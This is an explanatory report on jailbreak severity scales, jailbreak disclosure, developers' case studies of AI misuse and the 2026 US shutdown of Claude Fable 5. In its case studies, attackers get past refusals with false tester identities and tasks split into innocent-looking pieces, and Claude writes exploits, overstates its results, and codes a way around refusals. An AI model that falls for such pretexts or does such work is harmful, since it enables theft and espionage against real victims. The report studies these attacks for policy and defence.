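OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards, is developing a broader scoring system called AIVSS, which covers data poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber describes AIVSS as the most natural place for a jailbreak scale and warns that the worst outcome would be a separate scale for every developer and regulator. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has a stake in the outcome.

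In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, also in the style of CVSS. It grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. The clearest difference is that this scale comes from an industry body, which gives it a better chance of becoming a common standard than one from a single developer.

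### Developers as their own graders

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) criticizes developers for grading jailbreak reports themselves, often using criteria they don't publish. Companies advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate what the testers find. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. He and Barton-Cooper say these companies listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are and set their own timetables for repairs.

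They support the CJS scale and want other developers to help extend it beyond cybersecurity. They also want every developer to publish detailed criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overrules the expert, its leaders should have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

The rule against lowering a score offers limited protection because it applies only after someone has scored the axes, and a developer that scores the capability gain at zero never reaches that stage. The people who find jailbreaks aren't neutral either, since a more serious finding can bring them a larger bounty or more attention. If Anthropic is right, some of Pliny's evidence came from a different model.

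### Reporting a jailbreak

Developers can only grade the jailbreaks they hear about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the routes for reporting one varied widely in August 2026.

| Developer | Route | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open programme on the platform HackerOne | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; researchers may warn other developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
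| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Bug bounty | Researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
| OpenAI, the same weapons | Bug bounty | Similar; the agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No way to describe the technique and no guarantee of action |
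| SpaceXAI | An email address | No public commitments on handling |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's address, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Google may be right that the underlying weakness will take a long time to fix, but a temporary fix for a dangerous technique is still worth having, and the company can't make one without a description of the technique.

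Confidentiality agreements are meant to stop criminals from using a jailbreak before the developer fixes it. The objection is that these agreements have no end date. In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally stay silent for a few months while the company works on a fix, then publish. A permanent ban hides how long fixes take and may prevent a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Some researchers refuse to sign and post their jailbreaks on X instead.

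Secrecy also affects the severity score. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero for discoverability, the minimum. If the reporter gives up on the company and posts the technique publicly, that score rises to the maximum in a day. A developer that ignores reports can therefore make a moderate problem serious.

Developers share some information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes procedures for exchanging details of jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities, but the agreement described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits the exchange to member firms, so independent researchers and companies outside the Forum don't benefit directly.

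Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard, warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and let researchers publish after a fixed period. They based the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into that centre's existing process. The tool still depends on developers' willingness to respond.

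### Severity levels and government action

No government appears to have tied a restriction, a repair deadline or a reporting duty to a level on any jailbreak severity scale. The US order against Fable 5 came before the CJS draft. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes officials responding to reports from Amazon and several other companies when there was no agreed measure of how serious those reports were.

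Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that developers' frameworks call for extra safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. A severity scale could add a rule for what happens when someone gets past those safeguards after release.

A government can base binding rules on a graded assessment, as CISA did in its directive on software flaws. A similar rule for jailbreaks might require a developer to notify the government of any CJS-3 jailbreak within a day, and to suspend the feature affected by a CJS-4 jailbreak until it has a fix. But legal consequences would give developers a much stronger reason to score the capability gain at zero, so the government would need its own testers or an independent body to do the scoring.

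## What misuse has happened, and what stopped it?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models, including government spies, thieves, romance scammers and propagandists. No user directed the 2026 break-ins by models under test, such as the one at Hugging Face, so they were not misuse by users.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company learns of suspicious activity from its detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user was. They ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the safeguards.

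### A Chinese espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

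People chose the targets, and software the group had built split each attack into small technical tasks for many copies of Claude. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

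The 80–90% is a share of the labour, not a measure of how well the attacks worked. Claude often overstated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything.

The group got past Claude's refusal training mainly by lying about who they were. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences, a form of role-play that most testers would call a jailbreak. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the prompts left out the wider plan.

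Anthropic's systems eventually detected the attack. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. It hasn't said when the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unknown. By then the group had stolen data and had apparently passed its access to other teams. Closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, so the warnings to victims may have helped more than the bans.

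Other attackers have since adopted similar methods. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several AI agents.

### A Russian group with self-repairing malware

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One case involved a Russian-speaking espionage group whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones.

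The group used AI for phishing, break-ins and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents also checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the attackers to build new ones, but automation makes rebuilding far less work.

The group stole mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic eventually cut off the group's access. In its account of the case, Anthropic doesn't say when it detected the misuse, what alerted it, or how the group had got past Claude's safeguards.

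The group had compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, and Microsoft's own July 2026 report on this method gives the account some outside support.

### Data thieves and a hacktivist with stolen keys

Several attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases used API keys they had stolen from its customers. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense.

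Some of these attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another attack, they broke into a software company and used its systems to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In a third, they went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

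When the affiliates found AI keys on a victim's systems, they began using the keys to run their own attacks. They used one key for about three weeks. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the affiliates and worked with the authorities and victims to limit the damage.

A French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys in spring 2026. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. They took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. They also used Claude to build a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

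A stolen key defeats an identity check, because the person the company verified is the victim. The attacker's requests are also mixed with the owner's normal traffic, which makes them harder to spot, and a ban cuts off the owner too. Attackers can also set up new AI access at a victim's expense. SecurityBrief describes a Google investigation in which an intruder entered a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and asked for more computing power.

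### Virologists on a covert platform

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect its transmission and its ability to evade the immune system. The application suggested that civilians were doing the research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic decided to investigate even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

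Anthropic found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised their location and used a service that didn't retain their data. It also used a competitor's model as a fallback for requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned all accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic, and informed other AI companies and the authorities. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed it to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude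 helped edit its results.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and similar research can help develop vaccines. The case is therefore strong evidence that people evade access controls, but weaker evidence of misuse. The classifier blocked the original request as intended, but the bans interrupted the platform only briefly.

In another case that month, a researcher outside the US spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. If that is right, the classifiers limited how much Claude helped the researcher but did not stop the project.

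### Attackers usually look like ordinary users

The companies' other reports describe similar deceptions. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, government-backed hackers told Gemini they were students in a hacking competition. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic had Claude score radio staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the propagandist gave them neutral names and carried on.

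Sometimes the harm isn't visible in the conversation. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas, although it advertised the service as fully human. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some with users who said they were seriously ill. The deception was in the advertising and the payment system, which a classifier that reads the chat can't check.

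In these cases, simple lies were enough for some very damaging operations. The cases aren't a random sample, so we can't tell from them what percentage of attackers rely on such lies. Elaborate jailbreaks may be rare because attackers seldom need them, or they may be underrepresented here because companies are worse at catching the people who use them.

Stronger safeguards may also have pushed attackers towards weaker models. Apart from one case of distillation, the cases Anthropic published included no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models. That fits the test results for Fable 5, but Fable 5 was available for less than three of the nine months covered. The attackers did a lot of damage with less capable models, so protecting only the strongest model would not have stopped them.

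### Detection before and after the harm

In the cyber cases above, Anthropic acted after the attackers had stolen data. An attacker who can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours may finish before a human reviews the activity. By contrast, Google announced in May 2026 that it may have prevented a large-scale attack planned by a criminal by finding the attacker's exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI.

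Companies have more time to stop propaganda, because a new outlet has to build an audience before it can influence anyone. Anthropic closed the account of a French advertising firm that had used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles that Anthropic identified had drawn little response.

The operation in the Central African Republic was already reaching an audience through daily broadcasts on a local radio station. Anthropic learned of it from a tip by All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, so Anthropic's own systems evidently hadn't flagged it first.

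### Banned users return or switch models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another operation that came back after a ban, as the virology platform did. This influence operation, which probably came from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts for making videos, apparently with other companies' models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again noted that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The dating-app company also combined models, using Claude for conversation and other developers' models for profile pictures and suggested replies.

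Developers can make it harder for banned users to return. When OpenAI acted against a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Anthropic shared its findings on the dating apps with the other developers involved.

A ban also achieves little if the model did only a small part of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI closed accounts behind a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as creating fake leaked documents, and could continue much of the project without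 it.

### What the statistics leave out

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers every kind of policy violation, so it isn't a count of serious misuse.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe cyber misuse in more detail in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and recorded what each had used Claude for.

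| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising malicious files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from compromised computers | 56% |
| Disabling or evading security tools | 55% |
| Moving from one computer to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. The few who used Claude to move through a network had the highest average risk scores. Guru and colleagues calculate these scores from the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage. The number of different techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to risk. The Chinese espionage group used about 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk users, but received the maximum score of 100 because it linked them into a largely automated attack.

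The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 accounts are a non-random subset of the cyber offenders Anthropic banned.

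Differences in detection rates can greatly distort such figures. Suppose 1,000 unskilled and 100 skilled attackers use a model each year, and the developer catches 60% of the unskilled attackers and 10% of the skilled ones. Its records would contain 600 unskilled attackers and 10 skilled ones, so skilled attackers would make up 1.6% of the records but 9% of all attackers. If the developer then learned to catch 30% of the skilled attackers, their share of the records would roughly triple to 4.8%, even though the mix of attackers had not changed.

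Published case studies have the opposite bias, because companies pick the most striking examples. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Companies also have a commercial interest in what they publish. A dramatic case can advertise a capable model and an alert security team, and a company can easily leave out a failure that nobody else noticed. Anthropic doesn't name the organisations that the attackers robbed in the cases above, so outsiders can't ask them what happened.

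Adding the companies' figures wouldn't give a reliable total. Guru and colleagues count accounts, whereas OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) presents eight case studies: three on scams, four on covert influence and one on "virtual targeting". A single operation can use hundreds of accounts, and an operation that uses both Claude and ChatGPT could appear in both companies' reports.

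Police forces and national cyber agencies hear from victims whether or not a developer has caught the attacker, so they could provide a useful check. But victims can rarely tell from a phishing email or a stolen database whether the attacker used a model. Developers can see the requests but often not what happened afterwards. An outside publication may also depend on a developer's own data. For example, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches includes some of Guru and colleagues' results, so it can't independently confirm them.

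## What happened when the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. The government was concerned because researchers at Amazon had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though it cited no actual attack. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days.

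### Mistrust before the launch

Anthropic and the Trump administration had already clashed over who could use Mythos. In April, Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies, and then to about 40 more software companies, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Foreign governments and businesses wanted it too. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a further list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later added about 50 others.

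One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The White House said it threatened Anthropic with export controls when it learned of this. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had withdrawn the company's access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

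In a separate dispute, Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the two sides couldn't agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court.

The launch still went ahead. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government several times of its plan to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

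### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 soon after the launch, found the bypass and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

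Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern on Friday. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. President Trump had approved the decision, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's other models stayed available.

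The government and Anthropic give very different accounts of the hours before the letter. The government's version comes from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises Sacks's post on X. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) includes several of Anthropic's replies.

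| Point in dispute | Officials, Sacks and sources close to the government | Anthropic and sources close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the order | Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model | The government called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat |
| Response to the warning | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5 | The company never refused to fix anything |
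| Reaching Amodei | The company claimed he was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
| What the bypass opened up | The full cyber abilities of Mythos | A few minor flaws that were already known |
| Chinese access to Mythos | Suspicion of it was part of the reason for the order | The White House didn't raise it in the talks about the bypass |

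Most of these claims come from sources the journalists don't name, so outsiders can't tell who is right about the calls. But both sides agree that the government asked Anthropic to take the model down and that Anthropic had not done so when the letter arrived.

Lutnick's order did not mention American users, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that complying meant disabling the models for all customers. The company later added that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An email address or a payment card doesn't reveal a person's citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many users also reach Claude through another company's software. For example, an American firm's sales software might send prompts from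 the firm's staff in Canada to Fable 5 without Anthropic knowing who wrote them. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

### How giving a foreigner access can count as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. The department has sent many such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world. Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls on a particular frontier model.

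American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a Brazilian colleague at the next desk, the law can treat this as an export to Brazil, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick's order applied the same idea to a hosted AI model, so letting a Brazilian use Fable 5 counted as exporting it, whether the user was in Brazil or the United States. The regulations don't treat permanent US residents as foreign, so a Brazilian with a green card could have kept using the model if Anthropic had been able to identify them.

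The letter named two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

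Both are a poor fit for a chatbot. The Brazilian colleague in Texas learns the chip design, but a Fable 5 user only receives answers and never sees the weights, which stay on servers in the United States. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that this advice was still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power. The rule about spies covers only a few named countries, so it is an odd basis for cutting off Canadians.

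Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so giving them access amounts to slowly transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against this. Existing rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer the source code, and distillation is similarly laborious.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers a different argument, that a dangerous answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build or use a controlled cyber weapon. This avoids the problem with the weights, since the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop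 the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### What the Amazon researchers found

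Amazon didn't publish the report that led to the order. The most detailed account of it comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who designed the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report. Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, so she isn't fully independent, though her work for Commerce gives her some distance from the company.

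The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review, but it found the flaws when they asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris concludes that this wasn't a bypass. Anthropic accepts that it was one, but a minor one, and adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because testing a repair may require trying the attack it is meant to stop.

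Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the flaws Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest, also produced the same demonstration of the single exploit. An attacker who wanted these results had at least eight other models to choose from, and US export controls didn't apply to any of them.

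Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but other companies could easily have contradicted a false claim about GPT-5.5 or Kimi. The comparisons are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless. A test that every model passes can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one, and flaws that are already public or were planted by researchers may be among the easiest to find. If the same technique had worked on harder code, it might have revealed the expert-level flaws that the safeguards were meant to keep out of reach. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't mention trying it on harder targets.

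### The case for the order

Sacks relied heavily on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had considered Mythos too dangerous for the public only two months earlier, so a hole in Fable 5's safeguards mattered more than a similar hole in a weaker model's. Officials gave the same reason for singling out Anthropic, telling Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Sacks argued that a company that had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyber weapon could hardly dismiss a bypass of its controls as minor.

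Amazon was also a credible source for the warning. It stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly, so it probably didn't invent or exaggerate the problem to hurt the company. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too.

On Friday afternoon, officials had a report of a bypass and no agreed way to measure how serious it was. They could still justify a short pause, because taking a model down for a weekend is reversible and an attack on a bank may not be. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thinks there was no jailbreak and that the government handled the affair about as badly as it could have. Even so, he argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked, because a government needs to be able to make such a demand in an emergency and deserves some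 deference when it does.

That argument gets weaker with each day of testing. It also doesn't explain why the order took Mythos 5 away from vetted companies that were using it to repair their own software and didn't need a bypass.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered that the government was applying a standard no developer could meet. The company argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling a model whenever someone finds one "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It had said at launch that people would find such jailbreaks, and no tester had yet found a universal one. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. If so, they were asking for something security experts consider impossible.

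Anthropic objected to the procedure, not to the power itself. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and by Anthropic's account the government had presented its evidence only verbally. Days before the order, Amodei had written that governments should be able to block a model if outside assessments found that it posed unacceptable risks.

Some people suspected that the order was motivated by earlier disputes with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it, writing that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". Sacks denied any connection to the disputes and said the administration wanted the problem fixed and the restriction lifted. Both men may have been sincere, since Hegseth's department did not issue the order.

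Anthropic had the stronger technical argument about the flaws in the report. The government's best argument was for a pause of a few days while someone checked, and an open-ended ban on foreigners was a clumsy way to get that pause.

### Security researchers, Congress and allies

Moussouris and other security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. She compared the order to a 2013 international agreement on "intrusion software", whose wording was so broad that it accidentally covered the people who report flaws and respond to attacks. Exempting them took years of negotiation. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that in a recent demonstration he had used a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. He argued that restricting the strongest model leaves plenty of dangerous ones available.

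On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress challenged the restriction in twelve questions to Lutnick, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had evaluated all of them by the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic must do to have the restriction lifted, and whether the department had consulted other agencies, as the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology.

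At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, confirmed that no other agencies had reviewed the order and said that a letter of this kind didn't need such a review (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

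Allied countries lost access on the same terms as hostile ones. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries such as China, so the order mainly affected friendly countries and foreigners living in the United States. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes uncertainty among allies whose cyber capabilities suffered from the loss. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, reports anger among Europeans and argues that a measure aimed at attackers hurt defenders. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, with Trump present, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

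### How access came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington for talks on the weekend after the order, but the talks ended on Tuesday 16 June without an agreement. The letter from the four members of Congress, dated 18 June, refers to the model's "continued unavailability", although some websites claim that Fable 5 returned that day with nationality checks. The controls then ended in two stages.

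On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". He exempted Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Its users were easier to vet, because the government could check a list of organisations that run American infrastructure but not the millions of people who might use Fable 5.

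On 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which covers both ordinary and deemed exports. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, without nationality checks. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other American and foreign partners could have Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over access after the licence requirement ended.

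### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a variation designed to get past it.

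In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that the new classifier's extra false alarms fall on the routine coding and debugging that defenders do all day. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so their defensive work now goes to a weaker model, while attackers can use any model they like. She also expects other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar government action.

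Part of the tightening lasted only until September, when Fable 5.1 came out and was allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which was most of what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Either the risk had fallen by then, perhaps because other models had caught up, or the block had never been very useful.

Anthropic also made commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, government testers will get expanded access before release, both to the model and to its safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work with them.
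- **Reporting.** The company will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- **Resources.** It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- **Common standards.** It will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

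Lutnick described similar promises in his letter of 30 June. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look proactively for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also began drafting the jailbreak severity scale and set up a team to monitor incoming jailbreak reports around the clock.

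### CAISI's assessment of the safeguards

The most useful independent opinion would come from CAISI, the government's testing centre. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have released its own statement, so outsiders can't see which attacks it tried, how long it tested, or whether it had reservations.

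If Anthropic has described CAISI's verdict accurately, it is awkward for the government. When members of Congress asked at the July hearing who had assessed the risks, Kessler named CAISI and cited its work in defence of the order. Yet CAISI had apparently judged the original safeguards to be excellent. These positions don't strictly contradict each other. Strong safeguards can still have a weakness, Kessler was talking about the danger of spreading the model rather than the quality of its classifiers, and CAISI may have finished its tests after 12 June. A published evaluation would show which explanation is right.

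### What the 18 days achieved

Neither Anthropic nor the government has named an attack that the controls prevented. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because someone who abandons an attack for lack of a tool rarely leaves a trace. But blocking this bypass probably stopped no one, since tests on other models showed that an attacker could get the same results from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. The controls would have done more good if someone had been close to finding a universal jailbreak in June. Testers had found none by the time the model returned, and attackers could resume the search on 1 July.

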